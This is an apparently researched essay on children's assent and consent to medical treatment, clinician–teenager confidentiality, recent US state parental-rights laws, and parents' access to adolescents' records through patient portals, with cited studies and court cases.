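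These findings show that adults often handle assent badly, which is a reason to do it better. A deeper complaint is that the idea of assent makes no sense. *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings* asks how a child who is too immature to consent can be mature enough to give "affirmative agreement." Spriggs has a good answer. Assent can have a lower standard because parental permission, rather than assent, is there to protect the child. Jaylen can agree to sit still for an infusion without understanding what years of immune suppression might do.

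Some critics worry about older children instead. *Child's assent in research* reports that they argue assent weakens a child's position by replacing consent. A 15-year-old who understands her treatment as well as her mother does may reasonably resent being asked only to "assent" to it.

### Gillick and the power to say yes

In the early 1980s, the British government advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, a mother with five daughters under 16, went to court to have this guidance declared unlawful. She lost in the House of Lords in 1985 by three votes to two.

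Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once a child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to fully grasp what the doctor proposes. Lawyers call such a child Gillick competent. The test has no minimum age and applies to one decision at a time, so a 13-year-old may be competent to agree to stitches but not to heart surgery. For contraception, Lord Fraser added five conditions: the girl understands the advice, the doctor has failed to persuade her to involve her parents, she is likely to have sex anyway, her health is likely to suffer without the treatment, and the treatment is in her best interests.

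In England, 16- and 17-year-olds don't have to pass the test, because a 1969 statute lets them consent to treatment as adults do. Children can make healthcare decisions from age 12 in the Netherlands and from 15 in Denmark, while Switzerland and most Canadian provinces judge each case, according to *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015).

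### When a competent minor says no

In two cases after Gillick, the Court of Appeal rejected the common assumption that a child who could consent to treatment could also refuse it. In 1991 it allowed doctors to give antipsychotic drugs to a 15-year-old girl, known as R, who refused them during her lucid periods. The judges thought that her changing mental state made her incompetent, but Lord Donaldson added that a court could have overruled her even if she had been competent. A year later the court ordered treatment for W, a 16-year-old with anorexia who refused to move to a specialist unit. Donaldson compared consent to a flak jacket, which protects the doctor from being sued. The doctor needs only one, and it can come from the competent child, someone with parental responsibility or the court. W's refusal therefore couldn't stop a court from authorizing her treatment.

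England's Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2021 in the cases of two Jehovah's Witnesses, aged 16 and 17, who had agreed to surgery but not to blood transfusions. When a competent teenager firmly refuses treatment, doctors usually go to court rather than rely on a parent's signature alone.

The law gives a minor's consent to treatment more weight than her refusal, and there is a rationale for this. When she agrees, a doctor has already judged that the treatment will do her good, but when she refuses, her own judgment may be the only safeguard. Refusal can also lead to her death, while most treatments leave her alive to make her own choices at 18. The rationale is strongest for a treatment that works. One Jehovah's Witness with leukemia was 15 when a judge authorized transfusions against his will. He went on objecting, refused blood once he was an adult, and died. The court's decision gave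 him a few more years, and whether it was right depends on how much those years were worth to him, given that he had not wanted them if they required transfusions.

Martins, Eler and colleagues (2025), in *Is the capacity to consent different from the capacity to refuse treatments*, think doctors should respect a capable adolescent's refusal. They have a point about consistency, since a teenager who understands a treatment well enough to accept it usually understands what refusing it means. English courts don't really deny this, but they hold that understanding isn't enough when the stakes are high.

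*How to approach and take care of minor adolescents* (Michaud, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023) describes the kind of case where overruling a minor is hardest to defend. Tommy is 15, and his leukemia has come back despite several drugs and a marrow graft. A last treatment may extend his life but could have heavy side effects. Tommy refuses it, and his parents insist on it. He is also depressed, so his doctors should check whether depression is distorting his judgment. They should also check whether he really understands his situation, because people tend to assume that a patient does after years of illness. If he does understand, the usual argument for forcing treatment, that he will be glad of it as an adult, loses most of its strength, because no one is promising that he will live that long.

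### Mature minors in the United States

The American counterpart of Gillick competence is the mature minor doctrine, which lets a minor with enough maturity and understanding consent to treatment without a parent. Only some states recognize it, and they apply it differently. Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted it in 1987 in the case of a 17-year-old who had seen an osteopath about her back without her parents' knowledge. The court used the common-law Rule of Sevens, under which children under seven have no capacity to consent. Courts presume that children from seven to 14 lack that capacity unless someone shows otherwise, and that minors 14 and older have it.

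Some American courts have gone further than English ones in letting minors refuse treatment. In 1989 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukemia could refuse transfusions if there was clear and convincing evidence of her maturity, though it noted that her mother agreed with her. In 2015 Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled against a 17-year-old known as Cassandra C., who had refused chemotherapy for a lymphoma that doctors expected to cure and had run away from home after two days of treatment. Her mother supported her. The court did not decide whether Connecticut recognizes mature minors, because it found that she had not shown she was one.

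Most American minors who consent alone don't rely on this doctrine. Some are emancipated, which usually means they are married, in the military or living independently. Others rely on laws that let minors consent to particular services. Every state has such a law for testing and treatment of sexually transmitted infections, though some set a minimum age, such as 12 or 14. Many states also have them for contraception, prenatal care, treatment for drug or alcohol use, and some outpatient mental health care. A 14-year-old may therefore be able to consent to treatment for chlamydia but not for a broken wrist. Legislators passed these laws largely because they feared that teenagers would avoid care if they needed a parent's consent, so the laws seldom require anyone to assess the patient's maturity.

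These laws can also shrink. Idaho passed a law in 2024 that requires a parent's consent for nearly all of a minor's care.

### At what age can children reason about treatment?

In 1982, the psychologists Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell tested how well 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 could understand and reason about treatments for conditions such as epilepsy (*Principlism and contemporary ethical considerations for providers of transgender health care*). The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds did less well, but their preferences were as reasonable as everyone else's, according to Billick, Burgert and colleagues' summary in *A Clinical Study of Competency to Consent to Treatment in Pediatrics* (2001). Weithorn and Campbell's study is the source of the common claim that 14-year-olds decide like adults, but its participants were considering hypothetical illnesses,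 and none of them were in pain or about to have surgery.

The most careful measurement since then comes from a 2014 paper by Hein, Troost and colleagues, *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR)*. They studied 161 patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for a real study, in five kinds of hospital department, including cancer and lung care. An interviewer tested whether each child could understand the study, see how it applied to them, reason about joining, and state a choice. Experts separately judged each child's competence on the same four criteria.

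The interview classed 100 of the children as competent and 61 as not, and age predicted the result well. Competence was unlikely below 9.6 years and probable above 11.2. The best single cutoff was 10.4 years, with 81% of the competent children above it and 84% of the others below it. A rule based on that age alone would misjudge about 29 of these 161 patients.

Agreement between the interview and the experts was weaker. The interview scored 0.78 at distinguishing children the experts considered competent from those they considered incompetent, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, a pilot with 17 young people who might have inherited a heart disease, experts judged 12 competent to decide about genetic testing, while 16 passed an interview. The experts disagreed with one another in most cases.

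Some competence tests are too easy to be useful. Billick and colleagues asked 92 patients, the youngest aged five, 19 questions such as "What will the medicine do?" Of the 69 outpatients, 67 scored as competent. The researchers took the pass mark from a questionnaire for adult psychiatric patients, and they accept that children may need a different one.

The age of competence might therefore be 11 or 14, depending on the task. Hein and colleagues tested a calm decision about joining a study, with time to think and parents nearby. They warn that treatment decisions can involve fear and time pressure, which impair young people's judgment more than adults'. In surveys across 11 countries, reasoning reached adult levels at around 16, but self-control and resistance to pressure matured only after 18. Michaud and colleagues add that an adolescent who has lived with an illness for years may understand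 it better than expected for her age. Partly for this reason, they distrust standardized tests. They prefer that a clinician who knows the patient talk to her several times in a calm setting. But Hein and colleagues report in their 2015 paper that doctors making unstructured judgments tend to find a child competent when she agrees with them.

People also disagree about the age at which a child can decide about treatment. Priscilla Alderson asked 120 young people who had orthopedic surgery, along with their parents and clinicians. The patients had the most to gain from a low age, but Billick and colleagues report that their average answer was the highest, at 14, compared with 13.9 for the parents and 10.3 for the clinicians.

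Hein and colleagues would require consent to research from both child and parents from the age of 12, so that either could stop it, and would test children of 10 and 11 individually. They say that the data alone can't settle the matter. Spriggs, drawing on Salter, argues that being able to make a decision is different from having the authority to make it, and that whether a competent 13-year-old should decide alone is an ethical question that can't be answered by interviewing children. Many children prefer to decide with their parents rather than alone.

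### When parents ask the doctor not to tell

A child can't assent to or refuse a treatment without knowing what it is for. Yet some parents ask clinicians to hide the diagnosis. Suppose an 11-year-old girl has leukemia, and her parents want everyone to call it a blood problem.

Parents who keep a diagnosis from their child may believe that the word "cancer" would terrify her or take away her hope. Some families expect adults to bear bad news for the sick person, and telling a child would seem cruel to them. Other parents can't yet talk about the illness without breaking down. When the illness is HIV, a mother may also fear that her child will tell a classmate or work out how he caught it. These are serious reasons, and the parents may be right about how their child will react in the first week.

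Parents who don't tell a child that she has a fatal illness may be wrong to think she doesn't know. In *Children's Awareness of Fatal Illness* (1971), the nurse Eugenia Waechter asked 64 children aged six to ten, 16 of whom had a fatal illness, to tell stories about pictures. Only two of the 16 had discussed their fears about dying with their parents, but death came up in 63% of the group's stories. For *The Private Worlds of Dying Children* (1978), the anthropologist Myra Bluebond-Langner spent months on a ward with children who had leukemia, most of them between three and nine. The children worked out how ill they were from their treatments, from adults' behavior and from what happened to other children on the ward. Many then hid what they knew because they saw that the subject upset their parents.

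Both studies are old and small, and they come from a time when few children survived leukemia. *Talking about Death with Children Who Have Severe Malignant Disease* (2004), by Ulrika Kreicbergs and colleagues, is a larger survey of Swedish parents who had lost a child to cancer. None of the 147 parents who had talked with their child about death regretted it, while 69 of the 258 who hadn't regretted not doing so. But almost three-quarters of the parents who hadn't talked about death had no regrets, and those who had may have had children who wanted to talk. The survey is better evidence that talking seldom goes badly than that every family should do it.

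Clinicians usually respond to such a request by asking the parents what they fear will happen and what their daughter already thinks is wrong. They offer to help the parents tell her, or to tell her themselves with the parents in the room. If the parents still aren't ready, the common compromise is that staff will not volunteer the diagnosis but will not lie about it. The doctor tells the parents in advance that she will answer truthfully if the girl asks. When the girl does ask, the doctor can first find out what prompted the question, since "Am I going to die?" may mean "Will tomorrow's test hurt?" All staff on the ward have to know about the agreement, including the night nurses, who may be alone with the girl when she asks.

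The compromise puts the burden of asking on the child. Bluebond-Langner's findings suggest that some children stay silent to protect their parents, so a child who asks nothing may still be worried. Setting a date to review the arrangement helps, as it does with a trial of treatment. For HIV, the World Health Organization has recommended since 2011 that school-age children be told their diagnosis.

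Withholding information is hardest to justify with teenagers, because it can deprive them of a say in their care. In 1998 an English court heard the case of a badly burned 14-year-old who refused a blood transfusion because she was a Jehovah's Witness. Her doctors had not told her how painful her death would be without treatment, and the judge found that she was not Gillick competent, partly because she did not know this.

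## When does a clinician keep a young person's secret?

Parents sometimes ask a doctor to keep a diagnosis from their child, but when the patient is a teenager, it is more often the patient who asks for secrecy. A 15-year-old may want to tell the doctor something without her mother hearing it. Clinicians usually offer conditional confidentiality, which means they promise privacy except in cases such as serious danger, and explain these exceptions in advance.

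The American Academy of Pediatrics' current policy statement, *Confidentiality in the Care of Adolescents* (2024), advises pediatricians to respect a teenager's request for privacy wherever the law requires or permits it. They may have to break that privacy, within the law, to keep her safe. They should also encourage her to tell her parents important things herself, as far as she is willing.

### A confidential visit, step by step

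Suppose Karen Doyle takes Beth to the pediatrician because Beth's heart races before school. The doctor starts with both of them in the room. She asks Karen what she has noticed, then explains that she spends part of every visit alone with patients of Beth's age. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends time alone at each visit, and its *Adolescent Confidentiality and Privacy* advises starting in early adolescence. Making this routine is useful because if the doctor asked only some parents to leave, Karen would have reason to think something was wrong.

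The doctor also states the limits of privacy while Karen is still there, so that mother and daughter hear the same promise. After Karen goes to the waiting room, the doctor repeats those limits to Beth before asking anything personal. The doctor will keep what Beth says private unless she thinks that Beth or someone else is in serious danger, or that someone is hurting Beth. If Beth learned of these exceptions only after confiding something dangerous, she could fairly feel tricked. The doctor should also mention leaks she can't fully control, such as an insurer's bill or a test result in an online record.

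Teenagers don't always believe a doctor's promise of confidentiality or understand its limits. Jones and Boonstra (2004), in *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors*, describe a small study in which high school students heard a statement of conditional confidentiality. Afterward, 62% still thought a doctor would tell parents about a sexually transmitted infection. Beth's doctor can check her understanding by asking what she thinks her mother would find out.

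The clinician then moves from easy subjects to hard ones. Many clinicians use a checklist called HEADSSS, which begins with home and school and goes on to drugs, sex, safety and suicide. Beth says that some girls in her class have been tormenting her and that she panics at the thought of seeing them. She has tried a friend's vape twice. She has never thought about hurting herself.

Before Karen comes back, the doctor and Beth agree on what to tell her. Beth is happy for her mother to know that her heart is healthy, that she is having panic attacks and that she would like to see a counselor. She wants to keep the vape and the girls' names to herself. If Karen asks whether Beth is taking anything, the doctor shouldn't lie. She can answer that she keeps these conversations private, that she would tell Karen about a serious danger, and that Karen is free to ask Beth. Karen can infer from that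 answer that the doctor has seen no serious danger so far.

### Suicide, abuse and danger to others

The usual grounds for breaking confidentiality are a risk of suicide, physical or sexual abuse, and a serious threat to someone else. Michaud and colleagues note that the law permits a clinician to tell in some of these cases and requires it in others.

A risk of suicide is the clearest reason to tell parents, because they can lock up the medicines and stay with their child overnight. The clinician still has to judge how immediate the danger is. A boy who sometimes feels that life is pointless needs help but may not be in immediate danger. If he has chosen a day to end his life, he is in immediate danger, and the clinician should not keep that secret.

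Abuse is different because the parents may be the wrong people to tell. American clinicians must report suspected abuse to the authorities, and if the suspect lives in the child's home, telling the parents could put the child at greater risk. A threat to someone else may also require a call outside the family. If a patient says he is going to take a gun to school, both his parents and the police need to know.

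### Drugs, sex and eating problems

Clinicians disagree more about behavior that is risky but not an emergency. Michaud and colleagues describe Maria, who is 15 and sees her school nurse about stomach pains. She vapes, occasionally uses cannabis and has been drunk once or twice. For six months she has secretly been having sex with her 18-year-old boyfriend, and they don't always use condoms. She fears she is pregnant, but a test is negative. Her parents are strict and deeply involved in their religious community. She asks the nurse not to tell anyone.

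Michaud and colleagues don't say whether the nurse should keep Maria's secret. They recommend that she see Maria more than once, make sure Maria understands the risks, and discuss the case with a supervisor. The nurse should keep the secret only if she is confident that Maria will be able to act more safely in future. The boyfriend's age is the most serious complication. The nurse has to find out whether Maria can say no to him, and in some countries the age gap alone would require the nurse to inform the parents and the child protection authorities.

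Without that legal duty, there is a good case for keeping Maria's secret for now. Her drinking and cannabis use are worrying but occasional, and the nurse can help with contraception only if Maria comes back. That case would be much weaker if Maria were injecting drugs or driving drunk, or if her boyfriend were threatening her.

This approach works poorly for eating problems. A girl who has begun skipping lunch is in no immediate danger, and she may talk to a doctor only because her parents won't hear about it. But an eating disorder can do serious damage gradually, and hiding it is often part of the illness. Parents also provide much of the treatment, since they are present at most meals. Waiting for an emergency may mean waiting too long, so the doctor has reason to press for the parents' involvement early and to insist on it if the girl faints or her pulse becomes dangerously slow.

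### How a clinician tells a parent

When a clinician decides that a parent must know, she normally tells the teenager first. Suppose that at a later visit Beth says she has been thinking about suicide and has worked out how she would do it. The doctor explains that this is the kind of danger she warned Beth about at the start, and that Karen or Paul has to know today. Beth can still choose whether to tell her mother herself, ask the doctor to do it, or tell her with the doctor in the room. Richard Chung, lead author of the Academy's statement, told Healio in *Confidentiality a ‘bedrock’ principle of caring for adolescents* (2024) that the clinician would "partner with the youth to figure out how to inform a caring adult."

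The doctor then tells Karen only what she needs to know to keep Beth safe. Karen must know that Beth is thinking about suicide, what to lock away, whom to call at night and when the next appointment is. She doesn't need to hear about the vape. If Beth's despair began with a breakup, Beth can decide when to talk about that.

The adult doesn't always have to be a parent. Michaud and colleagues accept that a teenager may have good reason to keep her parents out, such as a risk that they will retaliate, and suggest involving another adult she trusts. An aunt can go with Maria to an appointment, though she usually can't legally consent to treatment. A clinician also shouldn't always give a warning first. If a boy is likely to run away or attack someone when he hears that his doctor will make a call, the doctor should make him and others safe before discussing it.

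Most secrets never reach this stage, and with those the clinician mainly encourages the young person to tell a parent. This can work slowly. In one study that Jones and Boonstra review, 41% of minors on their first visit to a family planning clinic said their mothers knew about it. That rose to 58% after six months and 72% after 15 months. But at each point, just under 40% of the girls said they usually talked with their mothers about sex and birth control.

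### Does a promise of privacy make teenagers talk?

In a 1993 survey, *Confidentiality in health care*, 58% of 1,295 high school students had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. Among those with a regular source of care, 86% would go to their usual doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with private questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drug use.

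Carol Ford and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether a doctor's promise of confidentiality makes a difference, which a survey of this kind can't show (*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, 1997). They played recordings of an office visit to 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student was randomly assigned to hear a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with limits, or didn't mention it. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

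| What the doctor promised | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% |
| Confidentiality with limits | 62% |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |

A promise of either kind also raised the share of students willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health, from 39% to 46.5%.

Some students who would return to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality would not return to one who mentioned exceptions. But a doctor can't honestly promise complete confidentiality, so she has to choose between a limited promise and saying nothing. The share of students who would return was nine points higher with the limited promise than when the doctor said nothing, although in groups of fewer than 200 students a gap of that size could be chance.

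The effect on disclosure is modest, about seven or eight students in a hundred. Most of the students who would confide in a doctor after a promise would apparently have confided anyway. But Ford and colleagues compared the promises with silence, and a student who hears nothing may assume the visit is private. None of the students heard a doctor say she would report everything to their parents, which would probably have put off many more of them. They were also healthy teenagers imagining a visit from a classroom. A frightened patient might care more about privacy, or might be so desperate for help that she talks anyway.

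### What teenagers say they would do, and what they do

For *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health* (2002), Diane Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin, with a response rate of 85%. They asked what the girls would do if the clinics had to tell parents about prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using all the clinics' sexual health services, stop using some of them, or delay tests or treatment for HIV and other infections. Eleven percent said they would give up or delay care for infections, even though the survey made clear that parents would be told only about contraceptives.

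That last figure suggests that a narrow exception to privacy can deter patients from using services it doesn't cover. The 59% is harder to interpret because it combines girls who would delay one test with girls who would never come back. The girls had also already chosen a clinic known for confidentiality, and they had an obvious reason to object to the rule. In a later national survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics, about 60% said their parents already knew they were there, according to MDedge. Most said that under such a law they would keep using the clinic or switch to over-the-counter contraceptives. About 1% said their only response would be to stop having sex.

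Predictions based on what minors say they would do can also be wrong. Texas began requiring parental consent for state-funded contraception in 2003, and researchers who relied on minors' stated intentions predicted many more pregnancies. Girma and Paton (2013), in *Does Parental Consent for Birth Control Affect Underage Pregnancy Rates?*, compared counties with and without state-funded clinics. Teenagers' clinic visits fell sharply, but underage pregnancies did not rise. One possible explanation is that girls got contraceptives elsewhere, since clinics in the federal Title X family planning program still treated Texas minors in confidence.

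Jones and Boonstra report a less reassuring result from McHenry County, Illinois, which in 1998 began requiring parental consent at its only public health clinic. Over the next two years, births to women under 19 rose as a share of all births in the county, while the share fell in similar counties nearby. The result covers only one county over a short period, so Girma and Paton's study is better evidence about pregnancy, at least where teenagers have another clinic they can use.

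The evidence that such rules affect clinic visits is stronger. In October 1992, Connecticut began letting minors get HIV tests without a parent's consent. In the following year, minors' visits to testing sites rose by 44% and their tests by 104%, while testing fell among people aged 18 to 22.

### The case for parents' right to know

Parents have serious reasons to want this information. A doctor sees Beth for half an hour, while Karen and Paul live with the consequences of what the doctor keeps secret. They may know things the doctor doesn't, such as a family history of addiction or what happened the last time Beth stopped eating. They also can't protect her from a danger they don't know about. And secrecy can protect someone who is harming a young person, as it would if Maria's boyfriend were exploiting her.

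In Alliance Defending Freedom's *TN governor signs key legislation to protect parental rights* (2024), a lawyer for the conservative legal group argues that government has shut parents out of critical decisions about their children's education and health care. Some parents' rights advocates also believe that providing contraception confidentially amounts to condoning early sex. To parents who hold that view, a doctor who secretly gives their daughter contraception is taking a side in her moral upbringing.

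The best reply is that giving parents a right to know may leave them knowing less. If Beth says nothing because the doctor would repeat it, Karen learns nothing and the doctor can't help. This reply applies only to teenagers who would stay silent without confidentiality, and the Ford trial suggests that many would talk anyway. For the ones who would talk anyway, confidentiality does keep information from parents. Its defenders therefore need another argument, such as that a 15-year-old has some claim to privacy or that she should learn to manage her own health. The Academy relies partly on the second argument.

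Parents are divided. Loch, McNeer and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Tennessee's Mature Minor Doctrine*, surveyed 1,026 Tennessee parents in 2021 about letting adolescents aged 14 and over consent to their own care. Support was 23% among parents whose question used the legal term "mature minor doctrine" and 43% among those whose question used the word "rule" instead and gave an example. Yet 63% of the first group and 72% of the second agreed that adolescents should be able to consent to mental health services. Many parents seem to dislike the general principle but accept it for particular kinds of care.

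### What Idaho and Tennessee changed

State legislators have nevertheless given parents more control. Idaho's 2024 law requires a parent's consent for most care, gives parents access to their children's health records, and lets parents sue clinicians who violate their rights. The ACLU of Idaho's *Fact Sheet on Senate Bill 1329, Idaho’s New Parental Involvement Law* (2024) warned that the law would endanger young people's health by making confidential care harder to get.

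According to *2026 Idaho Legislative Updates* (McCue, 2026), a lawyer's briefing for clinicians, the law soon made it difficult to treat urgent cases that weren't quite emergencies, created barriers to mental health care, and caused confusion over consent when parents share custody. Legislators responded with *House Bill No. 860* (Idaho Legislature, 2026), which took effect in March. Clinicians may now act without a parent's consent to address serious bodily harm, whereas the earlier wording required a risk of death or of imminent, irreparable injury. They may also diagnose pregnancy and provide prenatal care. The state's suicide hotline may help a minor in crisis and make a follow-up call within 48 hours, partly to encourage the caller to talk to a parent.

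The same bill repealed the law that let minors consent to care for sexually transmitted infections. Every state had allowed this, and Idaho is now an exception. The bill also repealed a ban on telling parents about a minor's mental health services. If Beth lived in Boise, her doctor could still see her alone with Karen's permission, but couldn't promise to keep the notes from Karen. A clinician must give parents the health information they ask for about their child, unless a court order forbids it, the record concerns abuse or neglect by that parent, or police investigating the parent for a crime against the child ask the clinician to withhold it.

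Another Idaho law, in force since July 2026, forbids clinicians and schools to keep a child's expressed interest in medical gender transition from the child's parents. McCue considers it unclear whether a clinician must volunteer this information or only give it when a parent asks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $100,000 per violation, so a cautious clinician may volunteer it. Chung told Healio that confidentiality often just lets teenagers ask questions out of curiosity without anyone reporting them, but an Idaho clinician can no longer safely offer that confidentiality when the questions are about medical gender transition.

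Tennessee also began with consent. Its *Families' Rights and Responsibilities Act*, in force since July 2024, generally requires clinicians to get a parent's permission before they treat, counsel or prescribe for a minor. Clinicians who knowingly go ahead without it can lose their licenses. The act makes exceptions for emergencies and for anything that other statutes or court decisions allow. It also forbids public employees from encouraging a child to keep things from her parents, and from withholding information relevant to her health from them unless the law requires it. A nurse at a Tennessee public school would therefore have little legal freedom to keep Maria's secret.

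In May 2026 Tennessee extended parents' access to their children's health records. According to the Tennessee Medical Association's *Final PC 883 (SB 259) Parent Access to Minor Children Records Summary*, parents can now see nearly all of a minor's mental health records. They can also see hospital records of care that the minor could lawfully receive without their consent, including contraception. A 17-year-old may therefore have the right to consent to treatment but not to keep it private, and the right to consent may be of little use to a girl who fears her parents' reaction.

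The exceptions are narrow. A clinician can withhold records if she has a duty to report abuse and believes that access would endanger the minor's life or safety. She can also withhold mental health records if the patient is likely to attempt suicide. This is odd, because a risk of suicide is ordinarily a reason to tell parents more, but she can do both by warning the parents about the danger and withholding notes that might make things worse at home.

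According to *New law requires parental consent for non-emergency care at schools* (Styf, 2024), Arizona, Florida, Iowa, Montana, Oklahoma and Texas had similar laws as of August 2024.

### What the courts have decided

The best measurement of such a change comes from Texas, where a father, Alexander Deanda, sued over the federal Title X program, whose clinics had treated minors in confidence since 1970. According to The Texas Tribune's *How Texas teens lost the one program that allowed birth control* (2024), a federal judge ruled in December 2022 that the clinics must encourage families to take part, as federal law requires, and obtain parental consent, as Texas law requires. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the consent requirement in *Deanda v. Becerra* (2024).

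Lauren Ralph, Gracia Sierra and Kari White examined records from 153 Texas health centers, as Gallagher (2026) reports in *Parental Consent Rule Tied to Fewer Texas Minors at Title X Clinics*. The number of patients under 18 fell from 11,496 in 2022 to 10,191 in 2023, a drop of 11.4%. The number of 18-year-olds, who used the same centers but didn't need parental consent, rose by 1.1%. After statistical adjustment, the change among minors was 9% lower than among 18-year-olds, just short of statistical significance.

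The decline was steeper among 13-year-olds (29.1%), boys (24.4%) and patients with limited English (22.2%). Minors who still came received much the same services as before. Some of those who stopped coming may have had parents who approved of contraception but couldn't take time off work to bring them. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the missing patients found care elsewhere, or whether pregnancies and infections increased.

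Far fewer patients stopped coming in Texas than the Wisconsin survey might have suggested. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 59% in Wisconsin included girls who would only delay a test, and many of the Texas patients' parents probably already knew about their visits. But the difference is another reason not to assume that teenagers will do what they say they would.

A case from Washington State has reached the Supreme Court. Shelters there must normally notify parents within 72 hours when a runaway child arrives. Since 2023 they may contact the state's child welfare department instead if the child is seeking gender-affirming or reproductive care. OPB's *US Supreme Court to hear challenge to Washington runaway youth law* (2026) reports that five sets of parents sued, arguing that the state can't withhold their children's whereabouts or health care decisions from them even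 briefly. They also challenge a 1985 law that lets people aged 13 and over make their own mental health care decisions.

The lower courts dismissed the case without deciding whether parents have such a right. None of the plaintiffs' children had run away, so the courts found that the parents couldn't show the law had harmed them. The Supreme Court scheduled arguments for December 7, 2026. Washington is defending the dismissal on the same ground, so the justices could rule on who may sue without deciding what parents are entitled to know.

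## What happened when teenagers' medical records went online?

At the end of Beth's appointment, she and her pediatrician agreed on what to tell Karen. But the pediatrician also has to write up the visit, and her note will usually appear on a patient portal, a website or app where patients read their records and message the clinic. Parents can often get proxy access, their own login to a child's record, so Karen may read about the vape that evening although nobody told her. Portals are the closest precedent for a household assistant, because what a parent sees depends on software settings rather than on a clinician's judgment about one family.

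### What hospitals have to show

American hospitals used to choose which notes to put online, and they commonly held back adolescents' notes. A federal rule under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 ended most of that freedom. The rule forbids "information blocking," which broadly means interfering with access to electronic health information without a reason the rule accepts. Since April 2021, hospitals have had to give patients and their legal representatives prompt electronic access to notes and results.

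*The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children's Medical Records* (2025), a letter from the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights to hospitals and clinics, explains that a parent normally counts as a child's representative under HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy. The exceptions are care that the child can lawfully consent to alone, care that a court has ordered, and care that the parent has agreed the child may discuss with the clinician in confidence. A clinician may also refuse a parent access to the records if she reasonably believes that the parent is abusing the child or that access would endanger the child.

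These exceptions apply to parts of a record. If a 16-year-old lawfully consents to treatment for a sexually transmitted infection, the clinic may be able to keep that treatment from her mother, but it must still show her mother the rest. The note about Beth's vape might fall under the third exception if Karen agreed to the private conversation. But Karen agreed aloud, in an exam room, and unless someone records her agreement, the portal will treat the note like any other.

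Beth's doctor has few other ways to hold the note back. According to *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access*, the Cures Act rule has an exception for preventing harm, but it doesn't cover a clinician who only wants to keep a minor's information from a parent. Another exception lets a clinic honor a patient's request for privacy, but clinicians may not "improperly encourage or induce" that request, so Beth would have to know that she could ask. The doctor could keep a second, hidden set of notes, but that would take too much work to do routinely. These limits are unlikely to change soon. The health department finalized a new rule on health software in October but postponed its proposals on information blocking (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

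### How a record gives a secret away

Templates copy a patient's medicines, past problems and screening answers into doctors' notes, and busy clinicians paste in text from earlier visits. If a boy's problem list includes a suicide attempt, a note about his sprained ankle may mention it.

For *Prevalence of Sensitive Terms in Clinical Notes Using Natural Language Processing Techniques*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2022) compiled 781 sensitive words and abbreviations about mental health, drugs, sex and trouble at home. They then searched all 1.34 million notes of the main types that clinicians at an Ohio children's hospital wrote in 2019. At least one of the terms appeared in 37.5% of the notes. Among adolescents, the share reached 66% to 73% in the long notes that doctors write when they admit a patient.

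Most of those notes probably contained no secret. The list of terms included "tobacco" and "mood," and a note that a patient had never smoked tobacco counted the same as one about a smoker. But the terms turned up in every specialty and at every age, so a hospital can't solve the problem by withholding notes from a few clinics.

Other parts of the system can also leak information. A chlamydia test may appear in the list of results even if the doctor hides the note, and the insurer may bill a parent for it. If a patient connects a health app to her record, the app may share the information with her parents.

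These records also contain parents' secrets. Newborns' notes often mention the mother's drug use or infections, which the father, and years later the child, can read. In one case of domestic violence, software copied information from a mother's record into her baby's, where the father could see it.

### Parents who log in as their children

The usual safeguard is to give the teenager and the parent separate logins that show different parts of the record. This works only if each person uses their own login. In *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, Ip, Yang and colleagues (2021) checked whether they did at three children's hospitals, two in California and one in Ohio. They collected all 25,642 messages sent to the hospitals from 3,429 accounts belonging to patients aged 13 to 18 between June 2014 and February 2020. They then used a program to search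 for signs that a parent was writing, such as "my son," a reference to the patient in the third person, or a parent's name at the end.

The program flagged between 52% and 57% of the accounts at each hospital. To find out how many it had missed, pairs of doctors read the messages from 200 accounts per hospital without seeing the program's results. At the Ohio hospital, the program had caught 72% of the accounts that the doctors thought a parent had used, and had wrongly flagged 9% of the others. If *p* is the true share of accounts that parents used, then 0.72*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*) should equal the 57% that the program flagged, so *p* is about 76%. The corrected figures for the California hospitals were 64% and 70%.

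Parents used older teenagers' accounts less, but the program still flagged 40% to 50% of accounts at age 17. At most 10% of the teenagers' accounts had a parent's proxy account attached, and at one hospital only 0.3% did.

In *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024) studied 2,088 messages from one of the same California hospitals. Parents had written 1,500 of them, or 72%, although the sample came from only about 200 patients.

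Ip and colleagues suggest several ways parents could have ended up using their teenagers' accounts. Staff may have given parents the wrong login, families may not have understood the difference between a teenager's account and a parent's proxy account, or teenagers may have shared their passwords willingly. Some parents may also have pressured their children or logged in secretly, but these numbers aren't evidence that most parents were spying. Because there was a shortage of proxy accounts, confusion is a likely explanation for many families. Adults share logins too. An earlier study of patients with diabetes estimated that other people had written messages from close to half of their accounts.

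The figures also cover only accounts used to send a message, about a third of all accounts at the California hospitals. Ip and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because a parent who only reads leaves no message to analyze. That is right for the accounts they studied, but the share of all accounts that parents use could be lower, since many of the accounts without messages may belong to teenagers who never log in.

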